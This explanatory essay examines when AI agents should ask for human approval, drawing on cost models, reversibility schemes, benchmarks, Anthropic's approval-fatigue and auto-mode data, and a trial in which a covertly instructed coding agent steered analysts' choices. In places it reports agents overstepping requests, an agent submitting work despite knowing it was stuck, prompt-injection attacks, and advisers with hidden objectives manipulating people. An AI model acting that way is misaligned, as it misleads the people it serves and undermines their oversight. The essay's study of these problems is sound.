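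An early prompt can also make later ones less effective. If answering it lowers her chance of catching a later $2,000 mistake by two percentage points, that costs another $2 on average, as much as the time she spends answering. An assistant that decides on each prompt separately will miss this cost and ask too often.

Several agents may also need the same person at once. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled agents that each lack a piece of information and can search records for it, ask the person, or work on other parts of the task. While the person answers one question, the others wait. Suppose two agents cannot continue without an answer, delay costs 4 per period for one and 1 for the other, and the person is available half the time. Answering the urgent question first makes the other wait two extra periods on average, at a cost of 2. Wang and colleagues call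 this the price of shared attention. In simulations with three or four tasks, a policy that took it into account cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three common rules for when to ask.

In the same model, an agent with other work to do may be better off asking sooner, because the person can answer while it works. A low number of questions is therefore a poor measure of good design. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, so it accounts for time spent waiting for answers but not for mistakes the person makes when tired of answering.

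### The value of deciding for oneself

People may want to make a choice even when the assistant would have made the same one. If *v* is the value of deciding for oneself, asking pays when

(1 − *p*)*cL* + *v* > *k*

With the same $200 loss and a catch rate of 10%, the prompt prevents $1 of losses and costs $2, so the assistant should book without asking. If making the choice is worth $1.50 to the traveller, the prompt's total benefit rises to $2.50, and the assistant should ask. The $1.50 is invented, and a designer would struggle to find the real figure. She may not care who picks her seat but care a great deal about deciding which evening she flies home to her family. If she has told the assistant to handle cancellations without her, *v*, the value to her of making the choice, may be negative.

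The value a traveller places on making the decision herself matters more as assistants improve. If the assistant is right 99.9% of the time and a mistake would cost $200, reviewing its choice would save her only 20 cents on average, even if she caught every mistake. An interruption that costs her the equivalent of $2 would then be worthwhile only if she valued making the decision herself, or if the possible loss were far larger.

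If *v* is added and is greater than *k*, the assistant should ask even someone who never catches a mistake. That may be right for someone who thinks about a choice and always agrees with the assistant, but it is much harder to defend for someone who taps "Yes" without reading, since they have hardly decided anything. A designer therefore can't justify a prompt just by assuming that every approval has the value *v*.

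### Steps that can't be undone

A mistake usually does less damage if it can be undone. If the traveller can cancel a wrong booking free of charge, she loses only the trouble of cancelling, provided she notices in time. Suppose there is a 90% chance that she does, and that cancelling costs her $10 in effort. A wrong booking then costs $29 on average instead of $200, and booking without asking loses only $1.45 on average. That is less than the $2 cost of a prompt, so the assistant should book and report, even if she would have caught every mistake if asked. With a non-refundable ticket, the average loss from booking without asking is $10 again, and asking may be worth it.

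A mistake early in a task can do harm beyond the step where it happens. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when agents should hold back, argues that an irreversible first step limits what can be corrected later. The loss in the formula should therefore include the options a step removes, such as the traveller's refund.

To decide when to ask, an assistant needs a way to identify which steps it can undo. In the agent system that *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes, developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling a page never does. Clicking a button can have many different effects, so a language model assesses whether each click needs approval.

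*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) offers a more detailed scheme that sorts agents' actions into five classes. An action is exactly reversible only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the person or agent who acted can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A message telling the client that the traveller will be late fails the third condition, because the client will still remember it after it is deleted. Swapping one flight for another fails the second if only the airline can restore the original seat. Restoring an old version of a file can also erase work that a colleague has added since.

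Waghmare and Sufi gave draft grades to 536 tools that agents use. They placed 333 in the safest class and more than half of the remaining 203 in the least reversible one. When one of the two reviewed 148 of the grades with an AI's help, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 tools as harder to reverse than the draft had. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could fix it, which suggests that reversibility may be hard to judge even for people who study it closely.

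They also applied their rules to recordings of agents at work, some of which had been attacked through hidden instructions. In 29 recordings, they could link the attack's success to a particular action. A simple rule based on whether an action reads or changes data would have stopped 18 of those actions for approval. Their own rule, which also depended on what the agent had read earlier in the session, would have stopped all 29. It would have caught the other 11 because it treated fetching a web page as a possible leak of information. Across 1,209 harmless recordings, their rule would have required 1,904 approval prompts, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule. The recordings don't show whether a person would have refused the actions.

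Designers can also make mistakes less harmful without having the assistant ask more questions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model or a better plan can't make an action easier to undo, but better tools can. Developers can add ways to reverse or compensate for an action, or rearrange the work so that irreversible steps come last. If an airline lets customers hold a seat without paying, the assistant can hold one on the 8 a.m. flight overnight instead of waking the traveller, then ask her in the morning whether to book it.

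### Questions that only the person can answer

An assistant has more reason to ask when it is unsure what the traveller wants, because only she can answer a question such as "Do you need to be there in person?" Her answer is worth as much as it improves the decision. Suppose the assistant estimates a 70% chance that she must attend in person. Booking a $240 flight she doesn't need wastes $240, while not booking one she does need costs her $600. Booking therefore loses $72 on average and not booking loses $420, so an assistant that can't ask should book. If it can ask and she answers correctly, it avoids both mistakes. Her answer is therefore worth $72, and the assistant should ask if avoiding the interruption is worth less than that to her.

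Some questions would tell an agent more about the user but aren't worth asking, because the answers wouldn't help it decide what to do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers wouldn't help it choose, but asking when they have to arrive could.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this calculation into a procedure for language models. The model estimates how likely each possible preference is, simulates possible answers to a question, and estimates how much better its choice would be after hearing them. It asks only if the expected improvement exceeds a set threshold. The tests included guessing games, medical diagnosis, online shopping and predicting which of three flights a user would choose. The procedure matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative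 in 18 of 20 conditions.

The procedure did less well when the penalty for each question was higher. In one set of tests, which combined guessing an animal with diagnosing an illness, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10, it scored 1.38 against 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored zero. A model that accurately estimated the value of answers shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks, so this one probably overestimated it. The tests used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

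### Agents that learn when to ask

Huang and colleagues trained a model to estimate the value of asking a question. During training, their system continued a partly finished task several times, sometimes asking a particular question first and sometimes letting the agent proceed as it normally would. The difference in results was the question's value to that agent. This value rises as the agent gets better at using answers and falls as it gets better at guessing, so the system kept updating its estimates. A small model trained this way had the highest average score in all ten test settings and beat its strongest rival by 13.2 percentage points on a travel task.

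The timing of a question matters too. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from agents' instructions and supplied it at different points in the work. On one set of tasks, they measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded when the goal had been unclear:

| When the agent learned the goal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 0.80 |
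| 10% of the way through | 0.78 |
| 30% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.44 |
| 70% | 0.39 |
| Never | 0.40 |

Information about which data to use kept its value for longer, until about halfway through. In the travel example, before comparing flights, the assistant should ask whether the traveller needs to be in Boston. It can leave the choice of seat until later.

Gulati and colleagues ran 100 sessions per model in which agents could decide whether to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 and Claude asked their first question around the middle of the task, which is too late to help when the goal is unclear. All three models are now out of date.

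A harder test of the same ability requires agents to discover that something is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, contradicted or made vague three to five essential details in each. Agents usually found these problems only after starting work, and could ask a simulated human about them. Four leading models solved between 67% and 91% of the tasks when given all the details at the start, depending on the model and the type of task. They solved between 1% and 39% when they had to decide what to ask.

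Some agents kept working from wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noted in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. The model became better at asking and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests it had learned something more general than a list of details to check.

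Newer models do far better. By December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with a score of 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.33. In these tests, a language model plays the human and supplies the missing detail whenever a question is specific enough. The scores therefore measure how well agents find the right questions and use the answers when the person is always available, knows what they want and never changes their mind.

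## What a click on Approve achieves

The simulated person in a benchmark reads every question, but real people are often busy with something else when an agent asks for approval. The agent is usually asking to run one particular command. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic then announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would by default use auto mode, an automated check that allows actions it classes as safe and blocks those it classes as risky. Users can switch back, and anyone who had already set a different default kept it.

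Anthropic justified the change with data on how people had been answering the prompts, and the data matter for any assistant that recommends first.

### Approving 97% of the time

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic took this as a sign that many users were clicking by reflex, but conceded that most prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands. This weakens the inference considerably, because if only 3% of commands deserve refusal, someone who reads every prompt carefully will also approve 97%.

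An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93% and attributed this to approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many similar requests. The refusal rate therefore more than halved between the two posts. We can't tell from approval rates alone whether users grew more careless, Claude proposed fewer bad commands, or both.

Many users evidently found the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. These figures don't show how well people read the prompts they still answered.

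### One dangerous command

To measure attention, a researcher has to plant a proposal that people should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

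Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, which is the catch rate of 13.6% used earlier to work out when asking pays. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
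| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These testers would have added almost nothing as a second safeguard. They refused six of the 116 commands that the check missed, which would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89% to 89.6%.

The check's false alarms also matter, because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. An earlier version blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions when Anthropic ran it on 10,000 real actions by its own staff. Anthropic doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the testers.

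The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but differences between testers might too. The testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the planted command.

Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, since about five in six dangerous commands got through even early on. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, an article from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, identify another cause, which is that some users lack the expertise to understand the commands they approve. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control.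 Even a well-rested reviewer would miss the problem without knowing what that role allows.

### How far the result carries

The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment where they had nothing to lose if a database was deleted. Developers protecting their own projects would probably do better, but they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the automated check. If they caught three times as many, they would stop only 41%.

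Other features of the study may have made the testers look more careful than they were. They knew that someone was evaluating them, and the planted command had replaced an ordinary one, so it may have looked out of place. A dangerous command that an agent arrives at while trying to solve the user's problem can look like a sensible next step, which makes it harder for both people and the automated check to catch. The earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted.

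Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 13.6% could reflect a careful minority who nearly always read the prompt, or everyone reading it occasionally. The new default could be worse for careful reviewers. Anthropic conceded in the earlier post that the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Careful reviewers can turn the prompts back on, but people tend to keep default settings.

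Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a product that gets more done when nobody interrupts it, and it reports that business customers using the check submit about 25% more code changes. An outside vendor recorded each answer as a yes or no, which leaves Anthropic little room to interpret the results in its favour. But the size of the gap depends on which dangerous commands the testers saw, and Anthropic doesn't list them. An independent group would need to repeat the study with its own set of commands.

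### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 for severity, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that scored 7 or above and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that used the automated check. Manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every level of severity.

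This evidence avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but it can't show that the check caused the difference, because users picked their own mode. People who turned on the check may have kept their agents away from live databases, for instance. Sessions with the check also tend to run longer, which gives more chances for something to go wrong and could bias the comparison the other way.

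Looking only at flagged sessions can also make one mode seem safer when the two are equally safe. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions in each mode, and serious harm occurs in six of each. If the safety systems flag 100 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions will be 6% and 2.4%. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish the number of sessions in each mode and how many it flagged.

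The 6.3% also doesn't measure how often people approve something harmful. Many users had given standing permissions, so in some of the manual sessions they may not have seen the harmful action before it happened.

### Why people reject plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic concluded that people scrutinise plans more, which is plausible because plans are in ordinary language and users see them while still thinking about what they want. A traveller would probably notice if her assistant planned to fly her to a meeting she would rather join by video, but she would be less likely to learn anything from a request to submit a payment form.

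The gap could also arise without any difference in attention. A plan combines many steps, and one bad step is reason enough to reject it. If users objected to 3% of steps, independently of one another, they would reject about 39% of plans with 16 steps. Real objections aren't independent, so this only illustrates how much of the gap might come from combining steps into plans.

Plans may also deserve rejection more often. The agent writes a plan when it knows least about what the user wants, whereas most later commands carry out something the user has already accepted. Some rejections may be requests for a small change, and people who ask to see a plan may already be more careful or have harder tasks. Planting errors in plans, as the vendor did in prompts, would show how much more closely people check them, but Anthropic reports no such test.

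Even so, a 39% rejection rate shows that people use plan approval to redirect the work, whatever their reasons. When users approve 97% of prompts, few of them change what the agent does next. This fits Anthropic's finding that users made most of the decisions about what to do and few of those about how to do it. Reviewing a single plan may give users more influence over the result than answering the dozens of prompts that follow it.

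The protection lasts only while the agent keeps to the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Someone who relies on the plan this way has little reason to read the later prompts, where a departure from it would appear.

### When design wears out the reviewer

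Mitchell and colleagues, of the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, blame the design of agents more than the people who click Approve. In their account, users have to pursue their own goal while inspecting the agent's work, and the agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. Most of the decisions it asks for are routine, so people get used to making them quickly and don't easily switch to slow, analytical thinking when a dangerous request appears. They add that extended use erodes the skills a reviewer needs.

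Mitchell and colleagues add that approvals from tired users could make later agents harder to oversee. Developers often train and evaluate their systems using signals from users, including approval. If a developer counts a hurried approval as success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which lead to more hurried approvals. They present this loop as a possibility and don't measure it.

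Judging by Anthropic's figures, an approval may reveal little about whether a command is safe. The testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, and ordinary users approve 97% of all commands. If a reviewer approves at those rates and 1% of all commands are dangerous, about 0.9% of the approved commands would be dangerous. This is only a rough estimate because the two rates come from different groups of people.

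Mitchell and colleagues would keep people in the process but change what they review. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so that the reviewer sees how they relate. Before a consequential step, it could offer alternatives instead of a single proposal to accept or refuse. An organisation could plant known errors, much as Anthropic's vendor did, and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training. It could also choose reviewers who don't benefit from a quick approval. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes.

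Several of these remedies depend on an employer having staff to rotate, so they would do little for a traveller using her own assistant. The paper reviews existing research and reports no test of whether the remedies together help people catch more of an agent's mistakes. It also has limited research to draw on, because most work on human oversight has concerned conventional AI, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who use coding agents.

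One of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Claude Code's users did adapt in one sense, since experienced users let it run with full automatic approval more often than newer users did. This reduced the amount of reviewing but did not necessarily improve it.

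The second objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but point out that a tired reviewer may not read an explanation, and that a wrong explanation can mislead. The last objection is that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. They consider this unproven, and doubt that training on users' preferences will produce such AI, because users often prefer fluent, agreeable answers that make them less sceptical.

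A fourth objection, from the tester study, is that an automated reviewer may outperform a human one even if the agent is imperfect. Better prompts would have to raise the human reviewer's catch rate enormously to compete with an automated reviewer on safety. Mitchell and colleagues have a stronger case when the reviewer must judge whether the work is what the person wanted, since that depends on knowledge the automated reviewer may lack.

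### Approval beyond code

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would extend the automated check to new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans, starting the following week. It had used its findings from coding to strengthen the check across its products, but it says the published data are specific to Claude Code.

Coding may be an unusually favourable case for the change. Developers can often reverse an unwanted edit to a file, and many of the worst mistakes, such as deleting a live database, are recognisable whoever makes them. In everyday matters, an action can be safe and still unwelcome. For example, a safety check has no grounds to block a $240 flight that a traveller can afford, even if she would rather stay at home, unless she has said so. Anthropic measured whether people and the check stopped harmful actions, not whether people felt in control, regarded the work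 as theirs or got the result they would have picked. An approval prompt that is nearly useless against dangerous commands could still be a good way to learn people's preferences, such as which evening they want to fly home.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, still gives approval a prominent place in its always-on agents, called dots. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working between conversations. OpenAI announced dots on 29 September 2026 in *Introducing dots*. By December, it was also offering them to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026).

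OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) promises to "keep important decisions in your hands". Users define what a dot may do on its own and can add custom rules, and a separate check takes place before a dot acts. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* adds that users can review the work, change its direction or pause the dot at any time. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that dots can complete some steps by themselves but ask for approval before sensitive ones. Dots therefore act first on some steps and recommend first on others, and the user's settings largely determine which.

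*Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's launch example of an early tester whose dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication. The dot prepared the invoice and sent it "after his approval". Recommending before acting works well here because the tester presumably knew whether he had done the work and what he was owed, so he could judge the invoice without technical knowledge. The dot had needed no approval until then, because its background research uses tools that can read his apps but not change anything in them. OpenAI chose this example to promote the product, so it is little evidence of how attentively people review requests after they have already seen dozens.

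OpenAI also took a different approach to coding. In September 2026, OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, advised users to start most tasks in a mode called "Ask for approval". In that mode, the agent edits files and runs routine commands in its workspace without asking, but asks before using the internet or going outside the workspace. Users have to enable automatic review themselves. Asking only in those cases should mean fewer prompts than asking about every command, and so less fatigue. But if users did no better than Anthropic's testers early in a session, they would still miss most dangerous requests.

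### Setting limits instead

Some people conclude from such figures that enforced limits set in advance should replace step-by-step approval altogether. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. They recommend specifying what an agent may do without approval, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need human judgement.

The limits Claude Code users set for themselves are discouraging. About half of command-line users had created a standing permission for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and that another 43% had rules "essentially equivalent in practice", such as permission to run any Python program. It's unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule. Either way, roughly half or more of those who wrote a rule had let almost everything through. Trębacz and colleagues describe the same tendency to write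 overly broad rules.

These rules may be broad because of the prompts more than because people are bad at setting limits. A developer whom the agent has interrupted thirty times will write whatever rule stops the interruptions, and the broadest rule does that most reliably. Writing the rules also required technical foresight, because permission to run Python programs sounds narrow but covers anything a Python program can do.

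Someone who caps an assistant's spending at $300, or forbids it to write to clients, is in a better position than someone who clicks Approve, because she sets the limit before any interruption, in terms she understands, and can tell what it excludes. Limits therefore replace approvals about money or recipients better than they replace approvals about commands. They work less well when the person hasn't yet decided what she wants. A traveller can cap the price of a flight before deciding whether to go, and an assistant that stays under the cap may still book a trip she would have decided against.

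## Who decides when the assistant recommends

A spending cap doesn't settle whether the traveller wants to go to Boston. If her assistant recommends the flight before booking it, she can decide that herself. The argument for recommending first assumes that, in general, whoever can accept or decline a recommendation makes the decision. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a similar assumption about professional work, that experts who hand a task to an agent "still make the decisions that matter", and summarises the trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin that tested it directly.

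### Fifty analysts and a farming cooperative

Herdağdelen and colleagues asked 50 analysts to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative, with Claude Code to help them. About 40% of the members had enrolled, and the board wanted to know whether to extend the service to everyone or end it. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news article about the trial, the board set one condition, that the service raise productivity by about 3 to 4%, but didn't define productivity.

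The analysts therefore had to make four choices of method before they could recommend anything. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out two options for each. An analyst could measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. She could compare the farms' productivity levels, adjusting statistically for other differences between them, or use difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over time. She could assess the enrolled farms or the full membership. Finally, she could count every farm equally or give more weight to bigger producers.

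Coin flips set the agent's preferences on these four choices and on the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to bring up each preference when the work reached that choice and to make the strongest case the data allowed. It was not allowed to invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it was allowed to change its position if the evidence clearly went the other way. The analysts didn't know about these instructions. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, reports that none of them guessed.

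### What the coin flips measure

A person and an assistant can agree without either influencing the other. Suppose nine in ten analysts would measure yield per hectare without any advice, and the assistant always recommends it. Analysts would then agree with the assistant 90% of the time even if none of them read its recommendation.

We can't observe the same analyst making the same choice under both recommendations, but we can estimate the agent's influence by assigning recommendations at random. This creates two groups of analysts who differ, apart from chance, only in whether their agent recommends option A or option B. If a share *a* of analysts choose A when the agent recommends A, and a share *b* choose A when it recommends B, the agent's influence is *a* − *b*. This is zero if the agent makes no difference and 100 percentage points if everyone follows it.

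When the two groups are the same size, the share of analysts who go with the agent is

(1 + *a* − *b*) / 2

If the assistant had no influence, analysts would agree with its recommendations 50% of the time, whatever their own preferences. The trial's 86% agreement on the four choices corresponds to an influence of 72 points. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the same figure, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83.

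If the agent never pushed anyone towards the option it didn't prefer, about 72% of the choices would have been different had the coin landed the other way. The other 28% would have been the same, and about half of those happened to match the agent's preference. 新智元 reported in its headline that AI controls 86% of the experts' key decisions, but that figure counts these chance matches as control.

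The article also gives the agreement rate for each choice. The influence in the last column follows from the formula and is approximate.

| Choice | Options | Went with the agent | Agent's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per hectare, or per dollar of operating cost | 92% | 84 points |
| How to weight farms | Equally, or by production | 90% | 80 points |
| How to compare farms | Adjusted levels, or difference-in-differences | 82% | 64 points |
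| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms, or all members | 81% | 62 points |

The analysts knew statistics but were new to farming, which might explain why they followed the agent somewhat more often on what to measure and how to weight farms than on how to compare them. But with 50 analysts, the gap between 92% and 82% is only about five people.

### From four choices to one recommendation

The agent's preference had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of the analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069, meaning that if the preference made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. The result isn't statistically significant by the usual 5% standard, but it is far from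 showing that the agent had no effect. A rough calculation from the estimate and p-value gives a range from about zero to 35 points.

By that stage there was also less to decide, because each choice of method could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points and the board's threshold was only 3 to 4%. Suppose farms using the service grow 6% more per hectare but spend 5% more to do it. An analyst who measures yield per hectare finds a 6% gain and recommends continuing the service, while one who measures yield per dollar finds a gain of about 1% and recommends ending it. Neither has made a mistake, but their choice of measure left them little to decide once they had their estimates.

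Herdağdelen and colleagues checked whether this happened. Using only the options that coin flips had assigned to the agents on the four choices, they predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the 72-point result, but it fits the way the task worked. An agent could largely determine a recommendation without arguing for it.

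The traveller's assistant makes choices like these before she sees any flight. It decides which airports to search, how short a connection to treat as safe, and how much an extra hour of sleep is worth in dollars. It will recommend the $240 nonstop if it gives more weight to reliability than to money, and otherwise the free connection through Philadelphia. She can refuse the recommendation, but if it looks sensible she has no particular reason to, and the assistant's earlier choices will stand.

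### Persuaded or deferring

An analyst who followed the agent's recommendation may have weighed its argument and found it convincing, or may have gone along without much thought. Good advice is supposed to work by convincing people. A person who has no view on which of two options is better has reason to choose the one she hears a sound argument for.

Some evidence suggests that many analysts gave the choices little independent thought. KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent specialist might choose the other option. KIberblick compares this pattern to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or proposal mentioned. However, an analyst could have read the agent's argument closely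 and agreed with it without typing anything.

The analysts who already had a view provide a stricter test of the agent's influence. In 38 cases, an analyst had stated a preference before the agent gave its own. Analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed, a difference that Herdağdelen and colleagues put at 53 points. Whether the agent disagreed was random, so the difference shows that it changed analysts' minds and didn't only supply an opinion to those who had none.

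One of these analysts had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. After Claude Code had written the programs, it argued against two of the choices in the plan. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation." The reply reads like someone giving in, but a person who had been persuaded by the argument might have typed the same thing at the end of a long session.

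After the task, the analysts explained each choice in writing, without access to their conversations with the agent. 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. They may have done so because the arguments convinced them, or because they had merely gone along with the agent and its argument was the easiest reason to give.

To separate the effect of an agent's reasons from the effect of its preference, a researcher would have to vary the reasons and keep the preference the same. Some agents could state a preference with no argument, some with a weak argument and some with a strong one. If analysts followed all three groups equally often, they would be deferring to the agents. In the trial, every agent made the best honest case it could, so the results can't show how much of the 72 points came from the argument and how much from the agent's preference.

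People also follow AI advice when the reasons for it are bad. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options before and after consulting an AI adviser. They faced financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a friend. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote an option that the researchers had designed to be worse. These advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 87% of people still called the adviser helpful when it had only a hidden objective, and 79% did when it also used established influence tactics, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser.

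The experiment shows that people's readiness to be persuaded gives them little protection when the adviser picks the arguments. It also extends the concern from statistical methods to personal decisions, where one might expect people to hold firmer views. It doesn't show that the analysts were deferring, because its advisers, unlike the analysts' agent, were working against the people they advised.

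Even if every analyst was sincerely persuaded, they would have reached the opposite view on most of the choices if the coin had landed the other way. Persuasion still has some value, because an analyst who understands an argument can defend the choice to a board and notice when circumstances no longer support it, while an analyst who deferred can't do either.

### What people report afterwards

Only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent in any of their explanations, but they were explaining why they had chosen one option over the other. A person can do that truthfully without naming whoever suggested the argument, much as a doctor can justify a treatment without mentioning the colleague who proposed it. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately. The 15% is therefore weak evidence that they hid the agent's part or had forgotten it, although 新智元 takes it to mean that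 only 15% admitted where their views came from.

It matters more to whoever reads the report. A board that receives a well-argued recommendation from an analyst will normally take it as her independent judgement, and most of these explanations would have given the board no reason to think otherwise. Asking the analysts directly wouldn't have helped much, since 52% thought of the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Asking how confident they were wouldn't have helped much either, because on a scale from 0 to 100, those who followed the agent on all four choices averaged 71 and those who departed from it at least once averaged 73.

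An AI system can influence people without openly recommending anything, and they may not notice. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which participants wrote essays on subjects such as the death penalty while an autocomplete system offered biased suggestions. Their attitudes shifted in the direction of the bias, and most didn't notice. Neither warning them beforehand nor telling them afterwards made a difference. Turner concludes that analysts who ask people how much they relied on AI will get an incomplete picture of how much it influenced them.

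### The analysts who did without the agent

The 11 analysts who worked alone did worse than those who used the agent. Reviewers who didn't know which analyses had involved the agent found serious errors of method or coding in six of the 11 done alone, compared with three of the 50 done with it. The median time was 90 minutes for analysts working alone and 65 minutes for those with the agent.

These 11 analysts had chosen not to use the agent, so the comparison isn't randomised. They may have had less practice with modern tools, cared less about the task, or differed in some other way that would have led them to make more errors whatever help they had. With only 11 people, the true error rate for analysts like them could be anywhere from about a quarter to about four fifths. The difference is too large to be explained by luck alone, but it's unclear how much of it the agent caused.

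If the agent did prevent errors, it made the analyses more accurate while also taking judgement calls away from the analysts. It could do both because a coding error has a correct answer that an agent can supply, while the choice between measuring productivity as yield per hectare or yield per dollar depends on what the cooperative cares about. The agent had no better information about that than the analyst. Research on overreliance usually studies cases in which the AI is right or wrong, so its categories don't cover someone who accepts one of two defensible options.

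### How much weight the trial can bear

The trial used one task, with synthetic data and a fictional cooperative. An analyst whose reputation depended on the result might have argued with the agent more, or relied on it more for fear of making a mistake. Most participants were well qualified. According to 新智元, 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years of experience, and all had passed a test on causal inference. But just under a third had two years of experience or less. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that none of research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. A trial of this size could easily miss a moderate difference between experienced and inexperienced analysts, but it would probably have shown if the experienced ones were immune.

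A more serious limit is that the hidden instructions strengthened the agent's preferences. An ordinary agent might mention both options, or pick one without arguing for it, so its influence could be well below 72 points. It would still have preferences, though. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigning it a side, it settled on the same five options in 91% of runs.

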